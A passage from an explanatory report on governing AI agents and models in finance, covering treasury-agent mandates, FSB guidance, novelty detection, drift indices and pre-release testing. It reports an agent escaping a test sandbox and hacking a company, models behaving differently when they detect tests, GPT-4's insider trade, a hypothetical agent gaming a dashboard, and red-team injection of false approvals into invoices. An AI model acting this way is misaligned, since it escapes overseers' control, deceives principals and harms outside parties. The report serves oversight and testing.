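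This is compatible with the optimism about gap filling, because an agent can be good at working out what a human contract means and still be poor at writing contracts and keeping them. If a firm lets an agent draft its own mandate, a person should edit the draft carefully, because the agent is likely to omit contingencies. The evidence on broken promises applies less directly, because the benchmark tested bargains between agents, whereas a mandate comes from the agent's own principal. The benchmark also did not cover renegotiation or arbitration, which many human bargains depend on.

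CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a real AI company. One incident is not enough to estimate how often agents would misbehave in a treasury, but it shows that an agent under test can do harm outside the test.

All evidence of this kind is harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real money, so the test understates the risk. It may also treat an obviously artificial company as a game and cheat more freely than it would in a real one, so the test overstates the risk. A low rate of misconduct in a simulation is therefore weak evidence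 of safety, while a high rate is a reason to investigate but does not predict how often the model would misbehave in real use.

Scoring can also have loopholes outside tests. Suppose the manager's dashboard counts interest but not the fees for breaking a deposit early. An agent that learned this could report a record month while losing money.

### The end of the "synthetic employee"

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board suggested in its draft sound practices that, as firms use more agents, they could adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". This suggestion came last in a long list of example measures, which also included identifiers for individual agents, prohibited actions, and human approval for steps that are high-risk or outside the agent's original scope.

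The final version came out on 15 October without that suggestion. According to CNA, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret predefined goals in unexpected ways. The Board also said that closer human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should clearly define when an agent must seek approval. It said it strengthened the recommendations because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks involved.

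Some of the controls that firms use for staff also work for agents. A firm can give an agent an identity, a supervisor, a list of permissions and a regular review, and can withdraw all of them. But a firm can leave much out of a clerk's instructions because it expects her to fill the gaps. A manager who thinks of an agent as a colleague may shorten its instructions too, even though the agent may not fill the gaps as a clerk would. Clerks, unlike agents, are also deterred by the threat of losing their jobs or going to prison. The comparison with employees is still useful for setting an upper limit on an agent's authority, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do with that authority.

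### Writing the mandate

The mandate would still be weak if a manager improved the original instruction to "Maximise yield on idle cash. Follow company policy, act responsibly and ask if unsure." "Responsibly" relies on the agent's judgement, which is in doubt. Company policy was written for people, so it probably has no rule about a closed deposit platform. "Ask if unsure" fails when the agent is confident and wrong, as it was when it chose the 30-day deposit.

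A repaired version could read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the firm able to pay every bill on its usual date. Place cash that today's payments do not need in overnight deposits, at about the market's average rate. Beating that average earns no extra credit. |
| Prohibited means | No deposit longer than one night. No bank off the approved list, and no more than $5 million on deposit at any one bank. No borrowing. No payment later than the supplier's usual date. No splitting a transaction to fit under a limit. |
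| Priorities | If aims conflict, obey the prohibitions first, pay bills second, keep cash available third and earn interest last. Money counts as available only when it is in the firm's account. |
| Duty to ask | Ask the duty manager before placing cash if a usual market, bank or data feed is unavailable, if the action is of a kind not taken in the past 90 days, or if two readings of this mandate lead to different actions. Until she answers, leave the cash where it is and keep paying approved invoices. |
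| Expiry | This mandate ends after 90 days, or at once if anyone changes the model, its tools or its standing instructions. Treasury staff then take over. Only a signed revision can change it. |

On the Tuesday of the closure, an agent following this version would find its usual market unavailable, leave the $10 million in the account and ask what to do. On Wednesday it would pay the bills. The ban on long deposits would also have prevented the loss, but such a ban is easy to write after the event. The duty to ask is more valuable because it also covers closures and failures that nobody has described.

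The goal no longer contains the word "maximise". An agent that gets no credit for beating the average has little reason to search 2,000 options for an unusual one. But if the firm could always have safely locked up $10 million at one percentage point more, the ban on longer deposits costs it $100,000 a year. A firm that finds this too expensive can let a person approve longer deposits one at a time.

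The goal also covers how the agent earns interest, not just how much. The Board's draft recommends judging an agent on both whether it achieved its objective and whether its actions along the way were appropriate. It also suggests recording how the agent interprets success. It would take less effort to ask for this interpretation before the agent starts work. If the agent answers "the highest interest by month end", the manager knows she has to rewrite the goal.

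The priorities are in a strict order because putting a price on each one can give the agent the wrong incentive. Suppose the mandate instead charged the agent the $500 fee for each late payment. Holding back a $10 million payment for a day earns about $1,100, so an agent that subtracted the fee from the earnings would pay late on purpose and count a profit of about $600.

The expiry clause deals with change in the agent itself. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Board's warning, in its final text, that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. The clause also counters institutions' growing reliance on the agent. Daníelsson and colleagues describe how good performance in minor tasks leads institutions to give AI more important ones, and how the system becomes harder to switch off the longer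 it runs. If a manager has to sign a renewal every 90 days, keeping the agent running is at least a deliberate decision.

The rule that only a signed revision counts draws on contract law. Many contracts contain a merger clause, which states that the written document is the whole agreement and so excludes earlier drafts and conversations from a later dispute. *Generative Gap Filling* suggests that the instructions people give to models may become the text that counts, with merger clauses that apply to the models themselves. Such a clause would be useful in the treasury agent's everyday work because suppliers' emails reach the agent as text, just as its instructions do. If an email says "the treasurer has approved longer deposits this week", the agent should treat this as a claim to check, not as a new instruction.

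### What the repair still misses

The repaired mandate contains a mistake that appears on the first ordinary day. It ranks keeping cash available above earning interest, and money on deposit does not count as available. An agent that followed the mandate literally would therefore never place a deposit, although placing deposits is part of its goal. An agent that noticed the conflict would have to ask every morning which reading was intended. A human treasurer would see at once what the author meant. The firm can fix this by stating that permitted overnight deposits do not breach the ranking, but it will find such mistakes only if someone tests the draft against normal days as well as disasters.

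Other gaps are harder to see. The phrase "one night" is less precise than it sounds, because a British firm that places an overnight deposit on the Thursday before Easter gets its money back on Tuesday, five nights later. "Leave the cash where it is" is a sensible fallback unless the platform closed because the firm's main bank is failing, in which case it is the worst choice available. Whoever writes the mandate could add a clause for each case, but each new clause would have gaps of its own.

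Precise goals also help outsiders exploit an agent. Daníelsson and colleagues observe that human regulators can be deliberately vague, while an AI's clear, fixed objectives make loopholes easier to find. A fraudster who learned that the agent must ask before taking any kind of action it has not taken in 90 days would send a small, genuine-looking invoice first and the large false one a month later. The firm should therefore not share its exact thresholds with suppliers or banks, though its staff and regulator need to see them.

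The form of a mandate is also unsettled. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI labs on a framework for agents, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Until that framework exists, two banks could give similar agents very different mandates and both believe they have taken reasonable steps.

Finally, a mandate is still text that a model reads, and the model may not follow it. GPT-4 made its insider trade after being told that management disapproved. Separate software can enforce some clauses by checking a deposit's length, bank and amount before any money moves, but it cannot check whether the agent noticed that the mandate could be read two ways. The firm has to rely on the agent to ask in that case, and should assume that the agent will sometimes carry on without asking.

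## Detecting cases unlike the training data

If a firm cannot rely on a system to flag cases unlike its training data, it can add a novelty detector. Most models need one because their confidence scores are often highest where they have the least data.

### Why a model is confident where it has no data

Fitting a model means adjusting a formula until its predictions match past cases as closely as possible. This process doesn't test the formula on inputs absent from those cases. Many formulas can match the past cases about equally well but give very different predictions for inputs outside them.

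The simple lending formula sets the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), to −1 − 0.3x, where x is income in tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose a second developer fits the same records and gets −1 − 0.3x + 0.0016x². The extra term makes little difference at any income in the lender's records, which stop at $200,000.

| Income | Default probability, first formula | Default probability, second formula |
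|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| $100,000 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| $200,000 | 0.09% | 0.17% |
| $2 million | 3 in 10^27 | 95% |

The lender's records give it little basis for choosing between these formulas, yet one approves the $2 million applicant and the other refuses him. Both give a nearly certain answer because his income is so far from those in the data. As income rises, the log-odds move away from zero without limit, and large positive or negative log-odds convert to a probability close to 1 or 0.

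Developers can correct overconfidence on familiar cases through calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, about 10% of the loans given a 10% chance of default actually default. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a credit model on 1.1 million loans that the American platform Lending Club made from 2007 to 2016, then tested it on loans from 2018. Calibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 29 percentage points to 6. Much of the original gap probably arose because the training gave defaults extra weight, which raises predicted probabilities. But calibration is also based on past cases, so it provides no information about an applicant who resembles none of them. Calibrating the two formulas above on the lender's old loans would barely change either one, and they would still give conflicting predictions for the $2 million applicant.

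### Who applies and how they behave

Suppose a lender's borrowers are either employees, of whom 4% default, or self-employed people, of whom 12% default. The table shows two different changes from last year.

| | Employees' share of loans | Employees who default | Self-employed who default | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 4% | 12% | 5.6% |
| More self-employed people apply | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
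| Employees begin to lose their jobs | 80% | 7% | 12% | 8% |

If more self-employed people apply, the mix of applicants, P(x), changes, but the default rate within each group, P(y | x), does not. This is called covariate shift. The model's predictions for each group are still correct, and the lender only has to set aside more money for losses. If employees begin to lose their jobs, P(y | x) changes, which is usually called concept drift. The model still predicts a 4% default rate for employees, so the lender charges too little on the four in five loans that go to them. The overall default rate is 8% in both cases, so a manager who watches only that number cannot tell whether she needs a new model.

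Covariate shift is harmless only if the model has enough training data on people like the new applicants. If only one training loan in 500 had gone to a self-employed person, the 12% figure would be little better than a guess. The two changes also tend to occur together, since a recession alters both who needs a loan and who can repay it.

### UK banks in the pandemic

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning, software that finds patterns in data. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew's *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (2020) reports that about 35% said their models performed worse. The results cover 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), so 35% is roughly nine banks.

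The survey recorded whether an effect was small or large, but not how many decisions went wrong or what they cost. It also covered uses from customer service to financial crime, so the headline figure does not show how many banks had trouble with credit models. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers pause or reduce payments. They note that traditional models needed recalibrating too.

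Forbearance may also have hidden some of the damage. A borrower who has permission to stop paying doesn't fall into arrears, so his loan can look healthy after he has lost his job. The survey took place about five months after the first lockdown, and some banks that reported no harm may not have been able to see it yet.

The pandemic also changed who borrowed. The government guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan, an emergency loan for businesses, and lenders did not assess applicants' creditworthiness. A model trained on borrowers who had passed a credit check would have had little evidence about those who would have failed one.

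Half of the banks expected the pandemic to make machine learning more important, and none expected the opposite. The Bank of England concluded that firms needed more continuous monitoring and validation, since a model that passed a one-off test in 2019 could have been wrong by spring 2020.

### Zillow: the forecast and the managers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes, so it had to predict what each home would sell for months later. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business. It had also cut the book value of its unsold homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

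Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It was a bad time to buy. Annual growth in the number of homes sold at prices between $250,000 and $500,000, apparently the range in which Zillow was most active, peaked at 48% in May and later fell to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021). The market had changed, but most of the homes Zillow bought were presumably ordinary, so a detector that looked for strange houses would have found little.

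If the whole $304 million fell on the homes bought that quarter, the forecasting error was roughly $31,000 per home. That is 8% of the average price at which Zillow sold homes in 2021, which was $387,600 according to Zillow Group's annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*).

Shareholders who sued the company blame its managers for much of the trouble. According to a 2024 court order reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), they allege that Zillow had fallen behind competitors and that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to win more homes. They also say that purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, many of whom turned down its work, and unrenovated homes piled up. The reprinted rulings settle only whether shareholders can sue as a group, not whether the allegations are true. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*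 (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to overturn that decision, describes the changes to offers as manual adjustments to improve the algorithm's accuracy. If the shareholders are right, increases of up to 7% could explain a large part of the 8%, and a better forecast would not have removed them.

Zillow's accounts also suggest that the forecast was not the only problem. Its home-buying segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021, or about $57,000 per home sold, after losing $320 million in 2020, or about $60,000 per home sold. The 2020 loss per home is inflated because Zillow paused buying early in the pandemic and had to spread its fixed costs over fewer homes. Even so, the business was losing large sums before the 2021 forecasts went wrong, and write-downs of $408 million made up less than half of the 2021 loss. Zillow Group attributed the segment's disappointing revenue that autumn to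 its limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. Those delays would also have made forecasting harder, because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead for homes that waited longer for renovation.

When a firm makes offers based on a model, people are more likely to accept the ones that are too generous, and a test on past data won't reveal this problem. Suppose half of a buyer's valuations are 7% too high and half are 7% too low, so the average error is zero. If every owner who receives a high offer accepts it but only one in four accepts a low one, the buyer overpays by 4.2% on average on its purchases. A lender can suffer in the same way if the applicants it undercharges accept its loans and the ones it overcharges borrow elsewhere.

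### Measuring distance

The most direct way to detect an unfamiliar case is to measure how far it lies from past ones. For a single number, such as income, the software subtracts the average of past cases and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. If incomes average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, an income of $2 million is 97.5 standard deviations above the average, far beyond any sensible cut-off.

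Checking one fact at a time misses strange combinations. Suppose applicants' ages average 40 with a standard deviation of 12, and their time in their current job averages 10 years with a standard deviation of 8. An age of 22 is ordinary, and so is 20 years in one job, but a 22-year-old with 20 years in his job must have started at the age of two. The Mahalanobis distance, D, catches this by using the correlation between the two facts:

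D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the two facts measured in standard deviations from their averages, and r is their correlation. If r is 0.6, D² is 9.5 for the 22-year-old (a = −1.5, b = 1.25) but only 2.4 for a 58-year-old with the same 20 years of service (a = 1.5, b = 1.25). If the two facts follow a bell curve, fewer than one ordinary applicant in 100 has a D² above 9.5, while about three in ten have one above 2.4.

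To use the distance as a detector, a developer computes the averages, spreads and correlations of the training data. She then measures the distance for a separate batch of ordinary applications and sets the cut-off at the value that only 2% of them exceed. The software measures each new application's distance before the lending model runs and refers any application above the cut-off to a person.

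The method works less well as the number of facts grows. With 100 unrelated facts, D² averages 100 for ordinary applicants and typically varies by about 14 either way. Being 4 standard deviations from the average on a single fact adds only about 15 to an applicant's D², so the score looks unremarkable. Developers can reduce this problem by using fewer facts or by comparing each case only with its closest neighbours in the data.

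Distance also measures how unusual a case is, which is different from how risky it is. Someone who has repaid a dozen credit cards in full may get a high score, while a fraudster who copies a typical customer's details gets a low one. A detector can use only the facts that someone chose to include. On the day the deposit platform closed, a detector that scored only the treasury agent's invoices would have found nothing unusual, because no invoice recorded the closure.

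### Disagreement between models

A developer can also train several models on different random samples of the same records and compare their answers. The models should agree on a case that resembles many of the records, because they were all trained on plenty of similar ones. When few records resemble the case, each model's answer depends more on its own sample, so a wide spread of answers suggests that the case is unfamiliar.

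This check can miss the very cases it is meant to find if it compares the models' predicted probabilities. Suppose two models use the simple lending formula but estimate the effect of income as −0.25 and −0.35 instead of −0.3. For an income of $50,000, they predict default probabilities of 9.5% and 6.0%. For $2 million, both predict practically zero, so their predictions differ less for the unusual applicant than for the ordinary one. The developer can fix this by comparing the log-odds, which differ by 0.5 at $50,000 and by 20 at $2 million.

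Models of the same type may also make the same mistake, which no choice of scale will reveal. A hundred decision trees trained on this lender's records would probably all put the $2 million applicant in their top income group, so their agreement would not show that the prediction is reliable. Mixing different types of model helps somewhat, but a tree and the simple formula would both approve him. A distance check on the income field would flag him more easily than comparing models of the same or different types.

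### Conformal prediction

Distance and disagreement scores have no natural cut-off, but conformal prediction provides one. It gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the true outcome at least as often as the user specifies.

Suppose the lender wants sets that are right 95% of the time. It proceeds as follows.

1. It takes 999 past loans that the model did not train on, of which 920 were repaid and 79 defaulted.
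2. It gives each loan an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model put the chance of default at 8%, the score is 0.08 if the borrower repaid and 0.92 if he defaulted.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the cut-off, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Say this score is 0.85.
4. For a new applicant, it tries each outcome in turn and keeps those whose score would be 0.85 or less.

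An applicant with an 8% predicted chance of default gets the set "repay", because "default" would score 0.92, which is too high to include. An applicant at 40% gets both outcomes, because "repay" would score 0.40 and "default" 0.60, both low enough to include. The model then cannot rule out either outcome at the required confidence level, and the lender can refer the case for human review.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 loans (999 old and one new) is equally likely. The new loan's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls among the lowest 950 with a probability of at least 95%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a bad model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

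A distribution shift breaks the assumption. Suppose 5% of the lender's sets are wrong, all because they contain only "repay" for borrowers who then default. If a recession doubles the default rate among borrowers given a "repay" set, 10% of the sets will be wrong. The forms look the same, so the sets do too, and the lender won't learn that the guarantee has failed until borrowers stop paying.

Even in normal times, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it is an average over all applicants. If all 920 repaid loans score below the cut-off, then only 30 of the 79 defaulted loans can be among the lowest 950. The sets would be right for 95% of borrowers but wrong for 49 of the 79 who defaulted (62%). The lender can correct this by calculating a separate cut-off from the defaulted loans alone, but more applicants will then get a set containing both outcomes and need a referral. The $2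 million applicant would still get the set "repay" under the first formula, because the method starts from the model's probability.

Statisticians have developed corrections for some shifts. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the lender can give more weight to past loans that resemble today's applicants, provided it can estimate how the mix has changed. If borrowers' behaviour has changed, the lender can adjust the cut-off each time a prediction set proves wrong, but this requires learning loan outcomes promptly, which lenders don't.

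The same ranking method works well for novelty detection because it doesn't require outcomes. The lender calculates the distance score for 999 ordinary past applications and flags a new one if its score is among the 20 highest of the 1,000. As long as new ordinary applications stay exchangeable with the past ones, the method will falsely flag no more than 2% of them. There is no guarantee about the share of novel cases it will catch.

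### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of the lender's 10,000 daily applications are novel. A detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 9,950.

| | Novel | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 239 flagged applications are novel, about one in six. The detector is working properly, but ordinary applications outnumber novel ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

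A detector can be worth its cost even if five out of six of its flags are false. At three minutes each, the 239 flagged applications take about 12 hours of staff time a day. At $40 an hour, that costs the lender about $480 a day, or $12 for each novel case found. Preventing one bad loan could cover weeks of these reviews, provided that reviewers still examine each case properly when most flags are false.

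A manager who judges a detector by the share of its flags that are correct may make it worse. If she raises the cut-off so that the false-alarm rate falls to 0.5% and the catch rate to 50%, the detector flags 75 applications, of which 25 are novel. One flag in three is now correct, but the detector misses 25 novel cases a day instead of 10.

In practice, the lender knows only how many applications were flagged. It can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary applications, but the catch rate depends on what future novel cases look like. A catch rate such as 80% can come only from test cases that someone invented or kept out of the training data, and real novel cases may be harder to catch.

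The daily count of flags can also reveal a change that individual flags do not. If applications arrive independently, the count should stay within about 30 of 239 on most days. A day with 300 flags would be very unlikely by chance, so someone should ask what has changed, even if each flagged case looks harmless.

### Measuring drift over time

Lenders commonly track gradual change with the population stability index. They sort applications into bands, such as low, medium and high predicted risk, and compare each band's share now with its share in a reference period:

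index = sum over all bands of (now − then) × ln(now / then)

Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has risen or fallen. Suppose the shares were 50%, 30% and 20% and are now 35%, 30% and 35%.

| Band | Then | Now | Now − then | ln(now / then) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
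| Total | | | | | 0.14 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no important change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 suggests that the model may need replacing. The value here is 0.14, so the lender should investigate.

These marks are rules of thumb that spread through credit-scoring practice and its textbooks. They are not based on any calculation of what a shift would cost a lender or how much it would reduce a model's accuracy. They also stay the same however the bands are chosen, even though that choice affects the index. If the lender in the example combined medium and high risk into a single band, the same applications would give an index of 0.09, which by custom requires no action.

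The marks ignore the number of applications as well. When nothing has changed, random variation alone produces an average index of roughly

(number of bands − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications in the two periods. With three bands and 10,000 applications in each period, this is 0.0004, so a lender that waits for 0.1 ignores changes far larger than chance would explain. With ten bands and 100 applications in each period, it is 0.18, and a small lender would be investigating shifts that never happened. A firm would do better to calculate its own marks from the variation between quiet months, and then to ask how large a shift it could afford.

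A larger problem is that the index measures only who applies, not how they behave. In the earlier example, the rise in self-employed applicants from 20% to 50% gives an index of 0.42, which is well into the range usually taken as a reason to replace the model, even though the model is still right about both groups. When employees begin to lose their jobs, the index is zero, even though the model is now wrong about most borrowers. A manager who followed the usual thresholds would therefore replace the model in the first case and keep it in the second.

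Monitoring how a model uses its inputs can also miss changes in the data. Tiwari ranked the inputs by their influence on the model's predictions and found almost the same order in 2017 and 2018 (correlation 0.996), although the default rate in the data fell from 23.1% to 15.8%. The ranking barely changed because it describes the model, which had stayed the same.

### Why defaults confirm a problem late

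A lender that counts a loan as defaulted when a payment is 90 days overdue has to wait more than 90 days after making the loan to see a default. If it makes a loan on 1 January and the first payment is due on 1 February, the earliest possible default is at the start of May. Most defaults come later, because most borrowers make at least a few payments before they have trouble paying.

Rapid growth in lending can hide the problem for longer. If 5,000 of a lender's 100,000 loans have defaulted, its default rate is 5%. If it then makes another 100,000 loans in a few months, the rate falls to 2.5%, but only because half its loans are too new to have defaulted.

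Researchers face the same difficulty. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or that Lending Club had written off. Lending Club typically lent for three or five years, so many loans from 2018 were probably still open when the data ended and were therefore left out of the test. The data has 169,300 loans from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018. The fall in the default rate may therefore partly reflect which loans had finished early, and does not show that borrowers had become safer.

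A lender can get an earlier and fairer signal by comparing loans at the same age. If 2% of people who borrowed in January missed a payment within three months, and 4% of those who borrowed in April did, something has probably changed, and the lender can see the difference by July. Missed payments are weaker evidence than defaults, since some people forget to pay.

This comparison works less well for a small group, such as the staff of the employer that is closing. Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers in that town and expects two to miss a payment, but six do. Six or more would miss a payment by chance only about 1.7% of the time. But if the lender watches 200 such towns, about three will show a result like this by chance. The lender would need months more data to tell which town has a real problem, whereas one of its employees who read about the closure in the news could have reported it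 on the first day.

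## Testing before release

A novelty detector helps only once a strange case has arrived, while testing lets a firm see how a system handles some strange cases before any customer's money is at stake. A firm cannot test for events nobody has thought of, so it has to judge from the events it did test how the system would handle the rest.

### What a clean test proves

The calculation used earlier for a year without incidents also applies to test runs. If a system fails on each of n independent runs with probability p, a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, any p above the value where

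(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above 1 in 100, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. At 400 transactions a day, the treasury agent would need 75 working days to make that many.

Even a good system may not pass such a test. An agent that fails on average once in 30,000 runs has a third of the 1 in 10,000 failure rate the firm wants to rule out, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 30,000-run test. After one failure, the firm needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. If the developers repair the fault instead, they have a new system, and the old system's clean runs are weaker evidence about the new one.

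Repeated runs are also often less independent than they look. A firm could reach 30,000 runs by running 100 scenarios 300 times each. If the agent responds to a given scenario nearly the same way every time, the repeats add almost no information, and the firm has the equivalent of about 100 runs, which rule out only failure rates above 3%.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If a deposit platform closes without warning once in 500 days, a 75-day test on live transactions has an 86% chance of containing no closure. In that case, even 30,000 clean results would provide no evidence of how the agent handles one. The firm would do better to simulate closures. If the agent handles 300 varied simulations correctly, its failure rate during closures like those is probably below 1%. At one closure in 500 days, that is less than one failure in 50,000 days. The simulations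 measure only the failure rate during closures, so this last figure still depends on a guess about how often closures happen.

Testers cannot check everything an agent might do, even in response to known events. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps can follow about 9.8 million paths. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that most firms cannot afford thorough testing of multi-step behaviour, and conclude that someone must assess an agent's actions while it runs.

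### Replaying past data

The easiest test is to run the system on past cases with known outcomes. The lender mainly has to choose which loans to keep out of training. If it holds back a random sample, the model will have learned from other loans made in the same months, under the same conditions. Holding back the entire latest year is a harder test and closer to real use, because the model will always be deciding on applications made after the period covered by its training data.

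A developer should also record how many versions she tried. Suppose 20 worthless trading rules each have a 5% chance of passing a replay by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and a reviewer who sees only that rule will think it works. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board warns of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and poorly on new data. It cites evidence that AI models can be more prone to overfitting than other quantitative methods.

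A replay also leaves out how others would react to the algorithm's decisions. In a replay, selling $50 million of bonds doesn't lower their price, and paying a supplier late doesn't lose the supplier.

### When the model already knows what happened

Suppose the payment firm tests its treasury agent by replaying March 2023. On the 9th, the agent moves all the firm's cash out of Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators closed the next day. The agent's language model was probably trained on text about the collapse, so the move may not reflect good judgement.

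Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training ended. Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date did not prevent this, and hiding names and dates failed because models could work them out from context. Tests on periods covered by a model's training data therefore can't show whether a correct forecast came from skill or memory.

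A firm can test the agent on events outside the model's training data by replaying only the months after those data end. If they end in January and the firm tests in July, it has about 125 working days to replay. If closures occur on average once every 500 working days, there is a 78% chance that this period contains none. The firm must also block web search during the replay, since the agent could otherwise look up the outcome. A newer model with more recent training data leaves a shorter test period, or none.

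Inventing the banks, dates and prices mostly prevents the model from relying on its memory of real events, but the test then no longer replays what happened. This problem is easier to avoid with the lending model, because it learns only from the loans in its training data and the lender can leave out those from 2025.

### Inventing bad days

The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require investment firms to test every year that their trading systems and controls can withstand heavier order flow and market stress. The tests must include loads of twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm handled in the previous six months.

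These tests measure capacity, so a system can pass them and still sell at an absurd price. The standard is also low after six quiet months. If the busiest day in that period had one million messages, the firm tests two million, even though a panic might bring five million. RTS 6 separately requires firms to check before deployment that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets, but firms still have to think of most of the scenarios themselves. The standards don't cover the lender or the treasury agent, but both firms could use the same approach.

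Testing faults one at a time misses failures that occur only when faults combine. The loan default described earlier required both a closed deposit platform and a large bill due the next day. A list of 20 faults gives 190 pairs, which a firm can test, and 1,140 groups of three, of which it may have to test only a sample. For the lending model, the list might include a credit bureau that returns zeros, a doubling of unemployment and the $2 million applicant.

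The firm should write down the correct response before it runs each scenario, because a tester who reads the agent's explanation first may accept a plausible mistake. For the closed platform, the firm can take the correct response from the mandate. The Financial Stability Board also prefers that firms set thresholds before they see any output, though it accepts that this is harder with agents. It notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a language model's answer significantly, so each scenario needs several wordings. In one of its examples, a firm ran the same query several times, hours or days apart, to check that the answers stayed similar.

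A firm can learn a little about how an agent will handle unforeseen events by hiding some of its test scenarios from the developers. Suppose the agent passes 97 of the 100 scenarios the developers worked with and 80 of another 100 they never saw. The 80% is the better estimate of how the agent will handle an unforeseen event, because the developers could not adjust it to those scenarios. It may still be too high if the same person wrote both sets, since that person will have overlooked the same things in each. Treasury staff who have lived through a bank failure or a fraud are good candidates to write the hidden set.

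### Trying to break it

Red-teaming means assigning people to make a system fail. The Financial Stability Board describes a firm whose staff tried to make its agents take forbidden actions, such as accessing financial accounts. To test the treasury agent, a red team might send it an invoice with a false approval hidden in the text, or split one large payment into ten small ones.

A red team searches for failures, so its success rate does not estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. Its records can indicate how likely further attempts are to reveal new kinds of failure. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 40 failures of 25 different kinds, and 12 of those kinds occurred only once. A method developed by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure at about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. If every kind had turned up several times,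 the estimate would be close to zero. More attempts of the same sort would then probably find little, but a fraudster using different methods might still find new failures.

The firm must also contain the test, or its agent could escape as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A treasury test needs dummy accounts, passwords that don't work on real systems, and no connection to the bank. But a model may recognise a more artificial setting as a test more easily and behave differently. It seems best to accept some artificiality here and leave realism to the next step.

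### Running without authority

In a parallel run, the new system receives live cases and records what it would do, while the existing process makes the decisions. The outcomes of these cases are not yet known, so they cannot be in a language model's training data. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a retail lender that plans to run a complex machine-learning model alongside its older one and compare their outputs. It adds that such comparisons help most when the two models use different data or methods.

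If a lender's old and new models disagree on 3% of 10,000 daily applications, reviewing all 300 disagreements at three minutes each would take 15 hours a day. The lender might instead review a random 50, plus the largest loans. It should also sample some cases where the models agree, since both may make the same mistake.

Parallel running reveals less about the treasury agent, because the agent never works with the results of its own decisions. If the agent would have made a deposit on Monday and the clerk did not, the agent starts Tuesday with the clerk's cash balance, so a mistake that takes three days to build up may never appear.

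The firm also has to be willing to keep the old system if the new one does not test well. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that expected a machine-learning model to improve on the one its trading business used. In tests, the new model did not consistently perform better, including on stability, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

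### Starting with small sums

The last step gives the system real authority over a small amount of money. The treasury agent might pay 20 established suppliers, up to $10,000 a day in total. If every payment went wrong for 30 working days, the firm would lose at most $300,000. RTS 6 similarly requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the venues it uses.

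A live trial with small sums reveals problems that a simulation may omit, such as a bank that rejects a payment format, but not problems that arise only with large sums. A $100 million currency order may move the price in a way that a $10,000 order does not, and a capable fraudster has little reason to attack an agent that can pay out only $10,000. The firm should therefore raise the limit in stages and set a pass mark for each.

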